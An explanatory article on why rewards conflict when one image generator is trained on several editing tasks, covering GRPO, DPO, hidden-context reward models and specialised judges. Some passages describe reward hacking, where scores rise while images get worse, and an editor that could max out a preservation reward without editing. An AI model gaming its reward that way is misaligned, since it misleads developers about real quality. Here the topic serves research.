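# Reward conflicts when one generative model is trained on tasks with different standards

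## What does it mean for a model's rewards to conflict?

An image generator is usually trained in two stages. It first learns what images look like from a very large number of pictures and captions. Its developers then collect judgments of its outputs and adjust it to make outputs like the better-judged ones more likely. This second stage is a form of reinforcement learning, and each judgment is expressed as a number called the reward. A single generator now often handles several tasks, such as making a picture from a description, changing part of a photograph, or removing an object from one. Each task has its own standard of success, and most standards have several criteria, such as beauty, sound structure and faithfulness to the request.

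Loosely speaking, rewards conflict when a change that improves the model on one reward makes it worse on another. This description covers three different situations with different remedies. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a generator is trained on a reward.

### From noise to image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give a compact account of the flow version. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and a sample of pure noise $\epsilon$ and mixes them in some proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

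$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

A neural network receives the mixture, $t$ and a condition $c$, and predicts $\epsilon - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts with noise at $t=1$ and follows the predicted direction backwards until $t=0$. A classic diffusion model predicts the added noise instead, but the procedure is broadly the same.

The condition is everything the model receives for one request. For plain generation, this is a text prompt. For editing, it also includes the source image and often a mask that marks the area to change. The same condition with different starting noise gives different images, so a generator is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to every possible image under every condition. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy.

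### From human choices to a score

People cannot look at every picture during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would think. The usual raw material is a set of pairwise choices: a person sees two images made under the same condition and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those choices to scores. If $r(x,c)$ is the score of image $x$ under condition $c$, the probability that a person prefers $x^w$ to $x^l$ is

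$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Because only the differences between scores affect these predictions, adding the same constant to every score for one request changes none of them, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A score of 3 can therefore mean different things for different requests.

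In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) built an early general reward model for pictures this way, from 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. On prompts held out from training, it agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (65.3%). The Qwen-Image team instead had people grade single images from 1 to 5 and trained a reward model to predict the grade. They judged the resulting pictures better than those from a pairwise reward model.

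### Three ways a reward changes the generator

The most direct method is Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which comes from ImageReward. It connects the reward model to the end of the generator and uses backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how a small change in each parameter would change the reward score. Backpropagating through all the denoising steps would take a lot of computation, but ImageReward found that this was unnecessary. In a 40-step process, predictions of the final image all scored low up to about step 15, while after step 30 the scores generally distinguished good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the generator normally to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the final image from there, scores it, and backpropagates through that one step. Always using the last step made training unstable.

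Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, treats the reward as a bare number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to DeepSeekMath, a project on language models for mathematics. The policy produces a group of $G$ outputs for one condition, each output gets a reward $r_i$, and the method computes how far each one stands above or below its own group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

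This quantity is the advantage. Four pictures with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the update makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. Flow models posed a problem because the starting noise determines their whole path to the image. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes how Flow-GRPO solved this by adding randomness during denoising, which gives each step a probability that training can raise or lower.

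Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on human preferences: a high reward, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting policy. For any given reward, the best policy under that aim has a known form. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs only preferred pairs:

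$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w|c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l|c)}\right)$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The version for diffusion models applies the same comparison to individual denoising steps, because the probability of a whole image is hard to compute.

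Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write GRPO, DPO and several other methods as one update rule, in which a coefficient sets how strongly to push an output's probability up or down. The coefficient comes from the advantage in GRPO and from the label in DPO. Either way, an output gets one push per update, and all the pushes change the same parameters.

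### Three things called conflict

A *between-task conflict* exists when the same output is good by the standard of one task and bad by that of another. For example, a convincing new armchair in the masked area is a success if the user asked for a fill but a failure if the user asked for a removal. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *OneReward* that this is a problem when ReFL is applied to several editing tasks at once. Each request still has a better and a worse answer, so the conflict causes trouble only when the model receives one task's reward as if it applied to the other.

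A *within-task conflict* occurs when one output for a request is better than another on one criterion but worse on a second. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) gives the example of an expert comparing two paintings, who may praise the focal point of one but fault its blurred edges, and praise the clear edges of the other but fault its light. Knowing the task does not settle which painting should be preferred, so someone has to decide how much each criterion counts or leave the question open.

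*Gradient conflict* is a property of the training process and cannot be seen in the pictures a model generates. A gradient lists the parameter changes that would improve a measure fastest. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. For example, in a model with two parameters, task A might improve fastest along (4, 1) and task B along (−1, 1). Moving along the sum, (3, 2), still improves A but makes B slightly worse.

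Yu and colleagues add that conflicting gradients do no harm on their own, since their average is still the right direction for the average of the tasks. They say the conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other, as in the example, and the landscape is strongly curved. A step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than expected from the gradients.

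None of the three kinds of conflict implies the others. Even if two tasks never rate a picture in opposite ways, training on them may still push a shared parameter in opposite directions. Tasks with directly opposed standards could in principle be trained without interfering with each other, if the model responds to their conditions with largely separate parameters.

### Lookalikes

Rewards that differ only in scale can easily be mistaken for rewards that conflict. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) print the scores of eight sample images. The scores from HPS, a predictor of human preference, lie between 0.23 and 0.34, while those from an object detector lie between 0.4 and 1.0. If the two scores were simply added, the detector would usually determine which image scores higher, even if the two never ranked a pair differently.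 Liu and colleagues describe a variant of GRPO that corrects for this by computing the advantage separately for each reward, which puts the rewards in comparable units before they are added. Rescaling cannot resolve a conflict in which the same picture ranks first on one criterion and last on another.

People also disagree with each other about the same criterion. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers rank AI-made graphic designs on nine criteria, with five designers per criterion. Agreement was better than chance on all nine but only moderate, and the rankings for typography and spatial accuracy carried roughly twice as much signal as those for colour harmony. Each criterion had its own set of 80 prompts, so the data isolate this kind of disagreement well but cannot show how often one design wins on colour and loses on typography.

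Some disagreement between raters arises only because one is stricter than another. In one round of labelling in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), two people disagreed on 46 images, and on 44 of them the same person was the one who failed the image. More raters or a clearer rubric would help with this, but neither would remove a conflict within a task, where every rater may agree that one image is prettier and the other is better built. A single question such as "which is better?" doesn't separate rater disagreement from this kind of conflict, because a split vote may mean that people saw different things or that they weighed the same things differently.

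Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the symptom as scores going up while people find the images worse. Hong and colleagues trained an image generator called Janus-Pro on one reward at a time. When they used HPS as the reward, HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the depicted objects became less accurate. When they used an object detector instead, accuracy rose and the other two scores fell. This looks like a conflict between beauty and accuracy, and part of it may be, but reward hacking may also explain part of it.

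But the pictures also showed warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Such flaws appeared under every reward, and under HPS and the detector combined, although they are flaws by anyone's standard of beauty or accuracy. The rewards failed to register them. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108 of 202 pairs of one clean and one flawed image, barely better than chance. So when one score falls as another rises, that is weak evidence of conflict until someone has looked at the images.

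### Why DPO needs a winner

Within-task conflict is especially awkward for DPO. Its loss takes one winner and one loser, and the reward implied by the policy is a single number per image and condition. These numbers rank all the images for a request in a single order, so A cannot rank both above and below B. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) calls the limitation structural because one binary comparison cannot represent a trade-off.

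Suppose the prompt is for a picture of a violinist. Image A has beautiful light but a hand with six fingers, while image B has flat light and a correct hand. A scores two points higher than B on aesthetics and one point lower on structure. If the two criteria count equally, A is ahead by one point overall and will usually be labeled the winner. DPO then raises the probability of the whole image, including the extra finger, because the label doesn't record that A won on its light.

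The Qwen-Image annotators used a different rule for their pairwise data. They judged images by a fixed order of priority: match to the text, structural distortion, texture, and aesthetic appeal. Under that order B wins instead, but the problem remains, because training now makes A's beautiful light less likely along with its bad hand.

One could instead include the pair twice, as a win for A on aesthetics and as a win for B on structure. If $d$ is the difference inside the brackets of the DPO loss, the combined loss for the two entries is $-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest at $d=0$. The labels cancel, and training on the pair only pulls the policy toward the reference model's relative preference for A and B.

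Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) show in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that this is also the ideal result for a tie. In their experiments on translation and summarization, adding near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO kept the policy closer to the reference model and lowered its performance. Variants of DPO that give ties their own probability avoided this drop in performance. These variants would be of little use for the violinist, though, because A and B are far from equal and calling them tied discards two clear judgments.

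In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took a large public set of human choices between images and added four automatic scores to each pair. The correlation between the human choice and the aesthetic score was 0.0097. A correlation this close to zero shows that the two measures are unrelated rather than opposed, though the researchers read it as proof of conflict. Unrelated measures can still cause trouble because they will disagree on a large share of pairs.

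The team then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, with DPO on equal amounts of data chosen in different ways, and counted how often the result beat the untrained model on six automatic measures. The average win rate was 66.7% with random pairs, 59.0% with pairs on which the measures conflicted, and 78.7% with pairs free of conflict. Some of the gain from conflict-free pairs is expected, because four of the six measures were also used to select the pairs, but the win rates on the other two rose as well, one of them from 62.6% to 79.2%. Even the model trained only on conflicting pairs beat the untrained one on aesthetics 57% of the time, so the conflicts removed much of the possible improvement but did not make the model worse than it was before training. Jang and colleagues describe DPO as actively degrading a criterion when the overall label goes against it, which is a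 stronger claim than these figures suggest.

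## Why is the same picture right for filling a hole and wrong for removing an object?

Suppose a user masks a lamp that stands in front of a plain white wall in a photograph. A well-drawn vase is the right answer if the text asks for "a blue vase", but if the user only wants the lamp gone, the right answer is bare wall.

Gong and colleagues give their model a source image, a mask and a text prompt for every editing task. A removal has no new content to describe, so they use the same fixed prompt for every removal, such as "remove the specified object". Their annotators, however, judged fills and removals by very different standards. They compared fills on structure, consistency with the surroundings, match to the text and aesthetics. They compared removals only on removal quality, meaning whether the target was completely gone and the area was free of artifacts and unintended content.

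Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, build the task into their definition of an unwanted object. For a task $T$, they collect the objects that the request and the visible scene support:

$$\mathcal{S}_T = \{a : p_T(a \mid \text{visible image, mask, text}) \ge \tau\}$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability that object $a$ has such support, and $\tau$ is a threshold. An output fails if the masked area contains any object outside $\mathcal{S}_T$. The vase is in this set when the task is to fill a hole but not when the task is to remove an object, even though its pixels are identical. Wang and colleagues add that comparing the output with the original photograph cannot replace this definition, because the original may contain the object to be removed.

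### Why models draw objects that nobody wants

Most inpainting models nevertheless learn by comparison with the original photograph. Developers hide part of a picture and train the model to reconstruct it. If the hidden part held a dog, the dog is the correct answer. The caption usually describes the whole picture and may not mention the dog, so the model learns to produce objects that aren't in the caption. Wang and colleagues list this as one of three causes of unwanted objects, along with clues in the visible part of the picture and a tendency to follow learned habits over the user's instructions.

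Training on text makes the first problem worse. In *A Task is Worth One Word*, Zhuang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) say that text-guided inpainting models are biased towards assuming that a mask contains an object. Their clearest example is SmartBrush, which learned from object-shaped masks paired with descriptions of the objects. They had it fill random holes in photographs of places, with "scenery" as the prompt. They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to measure how far the results were from real photographs, with lower scores being better. SmartBrush scored 15.21, while an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion that had learned from random masks scored 2.84 with the same prompt.

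The visible picture can contain specific clues to what the mask hides. A shadow on the floor suggests that something is casting it. A mask drawn tightly around a dog has the outline of a dog, and *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows models redrawing the removed object from the outline alone. *CLIPAway* (Ekin, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which the model replaces a person on a surfboard with another person, and a plane at an airport with another plane. Prompting with the word "background" did not help, since the background of an airport photo may well contain planes.

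Some removal methods try to solve this by making the model draw only on what lies outside the mask. *EraseLoRA* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that these methods treat every object outside the mask as background, so they reproduce objects near the one they removed. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that the attention layers, which let each part of an image use information from the other parts, copy objects from a crowded scene into the hole. This would explain the pattern.

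Hardly any of this is a defect when the task is to fill a hole, because a photograph of a surfboard on a wave is more likely to include a rider than to show the board standing up by itself.

### Counting invented objects

In one simple test, an image classifier names the masked region before and after the edit, and the removal counts as a success if the name changes. Ekin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's inpainting model passed 70.45% of the time on a standard set of photographs. In the other 30% or so, the classifier's first choice was still the old object. A model that replaced a dog with a cat would also pass this test.

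Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniPaint*, designed a score that looks for new objects of any kind. It relies on the fact that a wall or lawn behind the removed object normally continues past the edge of the mask, while an invented object often sits entirely inside it. A segmentation model first divides the edited picture into regions. The score then takes each region $n_i$ that lies wholly inside the mask and joins up the adjacent regions that cross the mask's edge into one region $o_i$. A vision model called DINOv2 turns each into a feature vector $f$, and the hallucination penalty measures how different they look:

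$$d_{\text{hallucination}} = \sum_i \omega_i\,\big(1 - f(n_i)^\top f(o_i)\big)$$

The weight $\omega_i$ is the area of $n_i$ divided by the total area of the enclosed regions. If the segmentation model has cut a patch out of a continuous wall, the patch resembles its neighbours and adds almost nothing to the first term, whereas a phantom ship in open water adds a lot. A second term compares the whole filled area with the rest of the rectangle around it, to catch fills that contain no object but still don't match the scene. The sum of the two terms is the Context-Aware Feature Deviation score, and lower is better.

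On 300 photographs of real removals, where a lower score is better, OmniPaint scored 0.262. LaMa, an older model that takes no text and tends to leave blurry patches, scored 0.353, while an inpainting model based on the much more capable FLUX generator scored 0.461. The FLUX-based model also did worse than LaMa on a second set of 1,000 photographs, scoring 0.608 to LaMa's 0.466. A greater ability to draw convincing things therefore did not improve removal, and may have hurt it. OmniPaint supports its scoring method mainly with example pictures, so the small differences between methods deserve less trust than the large ones.

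Applying the hallucination penalty to a fill would penalize the blue vase, because a vase against a bare wall is an enclosed region that looks unlike its surroundings. The formula has no variable for the task, and it works because its users apply it only to removals.

### One model, two very different results

The gap also appears in human ratings. Gong and colleagues at ByteDance had 40 people rate the outputs of several commercial editors on 130 images for fill and 100 for removal. Black Forest Labs' FLUX Fill [pro] produced a usable picture in 50.97% of fills but only 15.92% of removals. Only 18.71% of its removals passed the check for removal quality.

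The pictures were reasonably well made. On a scale from 1 to 5, the raters gave the model's removals 3.97 for consistent texture and 3.39 for structure, compared with 4.16 and 3.46 for its fills. A reward model that scored only those two criteria would have barely penalized removals that most raters rejected.

Other products show that a model can be good at fills without being bad at removals. Ideogram did about as well as FLUX on fills, with 50.65% usable, and reached 70.14% on removals. Adobe Photoshop scored 45.22% on fills and 73.98% on removals. But these are closed products, and a company can run separate models behind a single interface. ByteDance was also testing rivals to its own model, which could have biased the results, but that wouldn't obviously explain why FLUX matched Ideogram on fills and did much worse on removals.

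Wang and colleagues got a very different result from a related model, FLUX.1-Fill-dev. Human judges found unwanted objects in only 27 of its 2,000 outputs, and an AI judge found them in 72. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "background", the counts were 274 and 675. But their test used large holes in landscapes, rooms and buildings, and did not involve removing a chosen object. It probably offered fewer clues such as a tight mask or a leftover shadow. The two evaluations also used different versions of FLUX and different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. A model can usually fill an arbitrary hole without adding odd objects and still fail when a user wants a particular lamp removed.

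### A judge without the task

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on both tasks without including the task in its input. To use invented scores, a picture with a new vase should score 0.9 as a fill and 0.1 as a removal, and a picture with a bare wall should score 0.2 as a fill and 0.9 as a removal. The training data contain two fills for every removal, the same ratio in which Gong and colleagues sampled the two tasks to train their generator.

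If the reward model learns by predicting these scores, its best prediction for each picture is the average over the tasks:

$$\text{vase: } \frac{2(0.9) + 0.1}{3} \approx 0.63 \qquad\qquad \text{wall: } \frac{2(0.2) + 0.9}{3} \approx 0.43$$

The reward model scores a picture with a vase higher than one without, for removals as well as for hole filling, because it can't distinguish the two tasks. A generator trained on this reward learns to add vases where users wanted only empty background.

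Changing the mix of data only changes which task gets the wrong picture. With these scores, the two averages are equal when fills make up about 53% of the data. Below that share, the wall has the higher average, and users who ask for a vase get a wall. A reward model that was given the task could favour a picture that scores 0.9 every time, while a single picture used for both tasks averages at most 0.63 at the two-to-one mix.

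### What comparisons teach when the task is missing

Most reward models learn from choices between pairs, and in that case the average is not quite what they recover. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks outputs by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. For an output $a$ in a set $A$, it is the average chance of beating an output drawn from the set:

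$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices between $a$ and $b$, pooled across all tasks, that go to $a$. An output ties with itself, so $p(a,a)=\tfrac12$.

The proof is short if one leaves out a regularisation term, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) does. Let $\hat u$ be the learned score. The training loss is at its minimum when each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

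$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side increases with $\hat u(a)$, and the right side is the Borda count times the number of outputs, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

With only the vase and the wall to compare, the vase wins two choices out of three. The reward model gives it a lead of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ points, which means a predicted win rate of two thirds. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training in general finds the scores whose predicted win rates come closest to those in the data, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. Here the predicted and actual rates match perfectly, so a developer who checked them against the pooled data would find no error, even though the reward model is wrong about every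 removal.

More outputs can reverse the ranking. Add two pictures of a smudged wall, each worth 0.1 as a fill and 0.5 as a removal, and assume that people always choose the picture with the higher score for the task:

| Picture | As a fill | As a removal | Average at two to one | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vase | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.625 |
| Bare wall | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.433 | 0.708 |
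| Smudged wall (each of two) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.233 | 0.333 |

The vase still has the highest average and still beats the bare wall in two choices out of three. But the bare wall beats the smudged walls in both tasks, while the vase loses to them in every removal. Those extra wins rank the bare wall first, so fills now get the worse picture. Even when the mix of tasks stays fixed, which task gets the worse picture can depend on which other pictures were in the comparisons.

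The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can assign any score to any output, and the same mix of hidden contexts for every pair. Real training departs from all of these. Gong and colleagues, for example, had annotators pick the best and worst of several candidates, so the resulting pairs were far from random. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses a version of the Borda count that weights each opponent by how often it is sampled, so the ranking depends on how the developers generate their candidates. We should not expect a real reward model to reproduce the exact order in the table, but the basic problem remains under any voting rule, because a single ranking cannot put the vase above the wall for one task and below it for the other.

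Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover even the order of the averages from comparisons that omit the context. They show that the learned order does agree with the averages when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every output. Annotators' passing moods might be roughly like that. Switching between fill and removal reverses the order of the vase and the wall, so this exception does not apply.

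A reward model that isn't given the task can still rank some pairs correctly. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the theorem to study pairs on which all the hidden contexts agree, and the reward model ranks those pairs correctly. A clean wall is better than a smudged one whatever the task, and a well-formed vase is presumably better than a deformed one. The model could therefore look accurate on a test set made up mostly of such pairs.

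A reward model can infer the task if its input includes the prompt "remove the specified object". Gong and colleagues give their reward model the prompt only when it assesses how well the image matches the text, so they name the task separately in every question.

The same problem has occurred in language models. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpful and honest answers and the other half reward harmless ones. The reward model's input didn't show which half a pair came from. They tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the jailbreaks, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. One trained only on the helpfulness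 data scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. One trained on both did so for 25.1%, and it kept most of the helpfulness-only model's ability to recognise helpful answers.

Their remedy for unlabeled data is to predict a range of scores for each output and judge it by the low end. The best version cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, but accuracy in recognising helpful answers fell by two percentage points. This caution suits jailbreaks, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. It would not help with the fills, because the vase's worst score is 0.1 and the wall's is 0.2, so the wall would rank higher even when the user had asked for a vase.

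### Telling the generator which task it has

Developers of image generators faced the same missing variable before they began using rewards for these tasks. PowerPaint, the 2023 model of Zhuang and colleagues, was an early attempt to do fills and removals in one network. It gave each task a prompt made of learned vectors instead of words. Training paired the object prompt, $P_{\text{obj}}$, with masks around detected objects and placed it after a description of the object. It paired the context prompt, $P_{\text{ctxt}}$, with random masks and no other text. The prompts were adjusted along with the network, so that $P_{\text{obj}}$ came to mean "draw the thing described" and $P_{\text{ctxt}}$ came to mean "continue the surroundings".

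For removals, the context prompt alone was not always enough. This isn't surprising, since some random masks cover whole objects and the model had learned to restore those too. Zhuang and colleagues therefore used the object prompt in reverse. At each denoising step the network predicts the noise twice, once under each prompt, and the sampler combines the predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon(P_{\text{ctxt}}) + (1-w)\,\epsilon(P_{\text{obj}})$$

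With $w=1$ the object prompt has no effect. With $w=7$ its weight is −6, and each step moves towards what the network would draw as background and away from what it would draw as an object. Removal thus uses what the model has learned about fills to avoid drawing a new object. In a user study, people preferred PowerPaint's removals 73.2% of the time, against 15.2% for LaMa and 11.6% for Stable Diffusion's inpainting model. OmniPaint later took a similar approach, with one learned vector for removal and another for insertion, and also gave each task its own set of trainable parameters.

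Giving the generator a task prompt does not fix a reward model that isn't given the task. If a developer trained PowerPaint further on the reward from the vase example, the prompt would specify removal, but drawing the vase would still get a higher reward. One way to match the reward to the task is to train on that task alone. *H3Remover* (2026) does this for video, using a removal-specific reward that combines geometric constraints, preservation of the rest of the scene and visual quality.

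## Why not train a separate reward model for every task and criterion?

If every task had a separate reward model for each criterion, no reward would average the vase's score over two tasks, and the between-task conflict would disappear from the reward. A reward model trained only on removals, for example, cannot score a removal as if it were a fill. The drawback is that this approach requires a large number of reward models.

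Before OneReward, ByteDance had already used separate reward models for different criteria. *ByteEdit* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a system for filling, extending and erasing parts of images, had three, and each needed different data. For aesthetics, experts picked the best and worst of four images per prompt. For match to the text, the team took badly captioned pictures from the web, had a language model write better captions, and trained the reward model on about 40,000 such examples to prefer the new caption. The third model scored individual pixels for coherence, and learned to tell real pixels from generated ones while the generator was training. Ren and colleagues suggested reward models tailored to specific editing tasks as a next step.

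### Counting the parts

Gong and colleagues judge fills on four criteria, extensions of a picture beyond its borders on the same four, and removals on one. If $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of criteria for task $k$, the number of separate reward models is

$$N = \sum_k |\mathcal{E}_k| = 4 + 4 + 1 = 9$$

A new task adds one model for each of its criteria, so a restyling task with four criteria would bring the total to 13. A new criterion adds one model for every task it applies to. Ten tasks with four criteria each would need 40 models.

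A developer could probably share some of these models between tasks. Beauty may mean much the same in a fill as in an extension, and sharing models for all four criteria between those two tasks would cut the total from nine to five. But the developer would still need human judgments from both tasks to check that each shared model works on both, so sharing would save less labelling than it seems to.

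Each separate reward model needs its own labels, its own training run, and calibration, meaning checks that its scores still agree with human judgment on the pictures the generator now makes. Gong and colleagues say this approach takes a lot of compute and is difficult to tune. Their own judge has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, so nine models of that size would take up 126 GB. The actual total could be much lower, because a narrow scorer can be much smaller than a general judge.

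Using a single judge instead of separate reward models mainly saves memory, training and upkeep. It doesn't necessarily reduce the number of evaluations, because a fill needs four scores whether they come from four models or one, and OneReward asks its judge a separate question for each criterion. Even a small set of rewards takes up hardware. *Edit-R2* (2026), which trains an editor on three rewards, reserves two GPUs on every machine for the reward models. On a common eight-GPU machine, that would be a quarter of the GPUs.

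The weights also have to be chosen. Fills and extensions each have four weights that must add up to one, which leaves three free choices per task, or six in total. Setting the three tasks' shares of training adds two more. Gong and colleagues avoided the first six choices by averaging each task's criteria equally, and they set the task shares by how difficult they expected each task to be.

Scores on several criteria have to be weighted even when a single reward model produces them all. *R²LR* (2026) uses one model to give each edited image four scores, and fixes each score's weight at 0.25. *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also predicts four scores with one model. It weights following the instruction at 0.4, preserving the edited object's other attributes at 0.35 and preserving the rest of the scene at 0.25, then combines the result with visual quality using two exponents that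 also had to be chosen.

### A system that accepts the cost

The Qwen-Image team chose specialised rewards for its 2026 model, Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, with three reward models for generating images from text and two for editing images (Xu et al.).

The first text-to-image reward scores how well an image matches the prompt, regardless of its beauty. It checks first for the right objects in the right number, then for their attributes, their positions, and finally their actions and poses. An image that fails the most important checks gets a low score whatever its other merits. The second reward is aesthetic and covers composition, lighting and texture. The third is only for pictures of people, because the team found that general aesthetic training wasn't enough for them. It covers facial proportions, skin and hair, and checks for faults such as the wrong number of fingers. It has its own dataset,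 with prompts drawn from portrait photographs.

Editing uses two reward models. The first receives the source image, the instruction and the result, splits the instruction into core and secondary requirements, and checks whether the result meets them. The second compares the face before and after the edit. All the reward models except this face scorer are vision-language models that the team trained further on human grades.

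The team also sorts prompts into categories such as portrait, landscape and typography, and gives each category its own weights. The portrait reward counts for more on portrait prompts, and match to the prompt counts for more on typography prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image scores one standard deviation above its group on portrait quality, one below on match to the prompt, and average on aesthetics. With portrait weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, its combined advantage is +0.3, so training makes it more likely. With typography weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the advantage is −0.5, so training makes it less likely. The same reward models can therefore be used to apply different standards to different requests, but someone has to sort the requests and choose the weights.

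The reward models run as remote services, apart from the machines that train the generator. When the generator finishes a batch, a background thread sends the images for scoring. The training machines wait for the scores only when they need them to compute advantages. Xu and colleagues say nearly all of the scoring time overlaps with image generation, so extra reward models do not lengthen training in proportion, though each still needs hardware to run on. The arrangement also suits GRPO much better than ReFL, which would have to backpropagate through the remote reward model.

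The team trained one generator on the text-to-image rewards and another on the editing rewards, then merged the two. In an online arena where people vote between unlabelled images, the final model's Elo rating was 78 points higher than the original model's for text-to-image and 93 points higher for editing. On the usual Elo scale, it would therefore beat the original in about 61% of text-to-image votes and 63% of editing votes. So a system with five reward models is workable for a large company. It is unclear from these gains how much each reward model contributed, or whether a single judge would have done as well.

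### What specialists can see

The team's clearest case for a specialist reward model is the face scorer. Their general judge could tell whether an edit had kept the overall structure of a picture, but it did not reliably detect small changes in a person's face. An editing model trained on that judge alone could get a high reward for changing a man's jacket even if it also slightly altered his face. The face scorer compares numerical representations of the two faces, so it can detect changes that a general description of the picture would miss. Xu and colleagues give no figures for how often the general judge missed such changes.

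Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar advantage in *PreserveReward*. They trained a reward model only to judge whether an edit had left the rest of the picture unchanged. On a benchmark of human judgments about this, their 9-billion-parameter version was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the best of five open general-purpose reward models. The commercial model GPT-6.1-Sol reached 82.7% without specialised training, so a strong enough generalist can match a small specialist. Li and colleagues object to commercial models because querying them repeatedly during training is expensive and slow.

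They then trained the same image editor with different reward models and had GPT-6.1-Sol rate how well it avoided unwanted changes, from 0 to 10. Before this training, the editor scored 8.86. A larger version of PreserveReward raised the score to 8.99, a small gain, while four of the five general reward models lowered it, one of them to 8.47. However, the test measures only what PreserveReward was built to reward, so an editor that returned every photograph untouched would get full marks. A preservation reward has to be combined with one that checks whether the edit was made, which is presumably why the Qwen-Image team paired its face scorer with a reward for following instructions.

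A model can also easily score well on a narrow reward without doing the task well. In *RePainter*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to remove price tags, watermarks and advertising text from product photographs. One of their rewards was 1 if a text detector found no text in the masked area and 0 otherwise. Training on that reward alone removed the text but left patches of the wrong colour. A second reward, for matching the pixels of a clean photograph inside the mask, fixed most of the colour errors but left faint edges. A third, which compared the structure of the whole image with the clean version, removed the edges. The evidence for this sequence is a set of example pictures.

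Guo and colleagues needed no new human preference labels for these three rewards, because two are short formulas and the third uses an existing text detector. The formulas need a clean version of every training photograph, which the team had in its own dataset of 100,000 images. People accepted 85.2% of RePainter's removals and 67.4% of those from the released OneReward model. The comparison favoured RePainter, the specialist model, because the test images came from the same dataset it had trained on.

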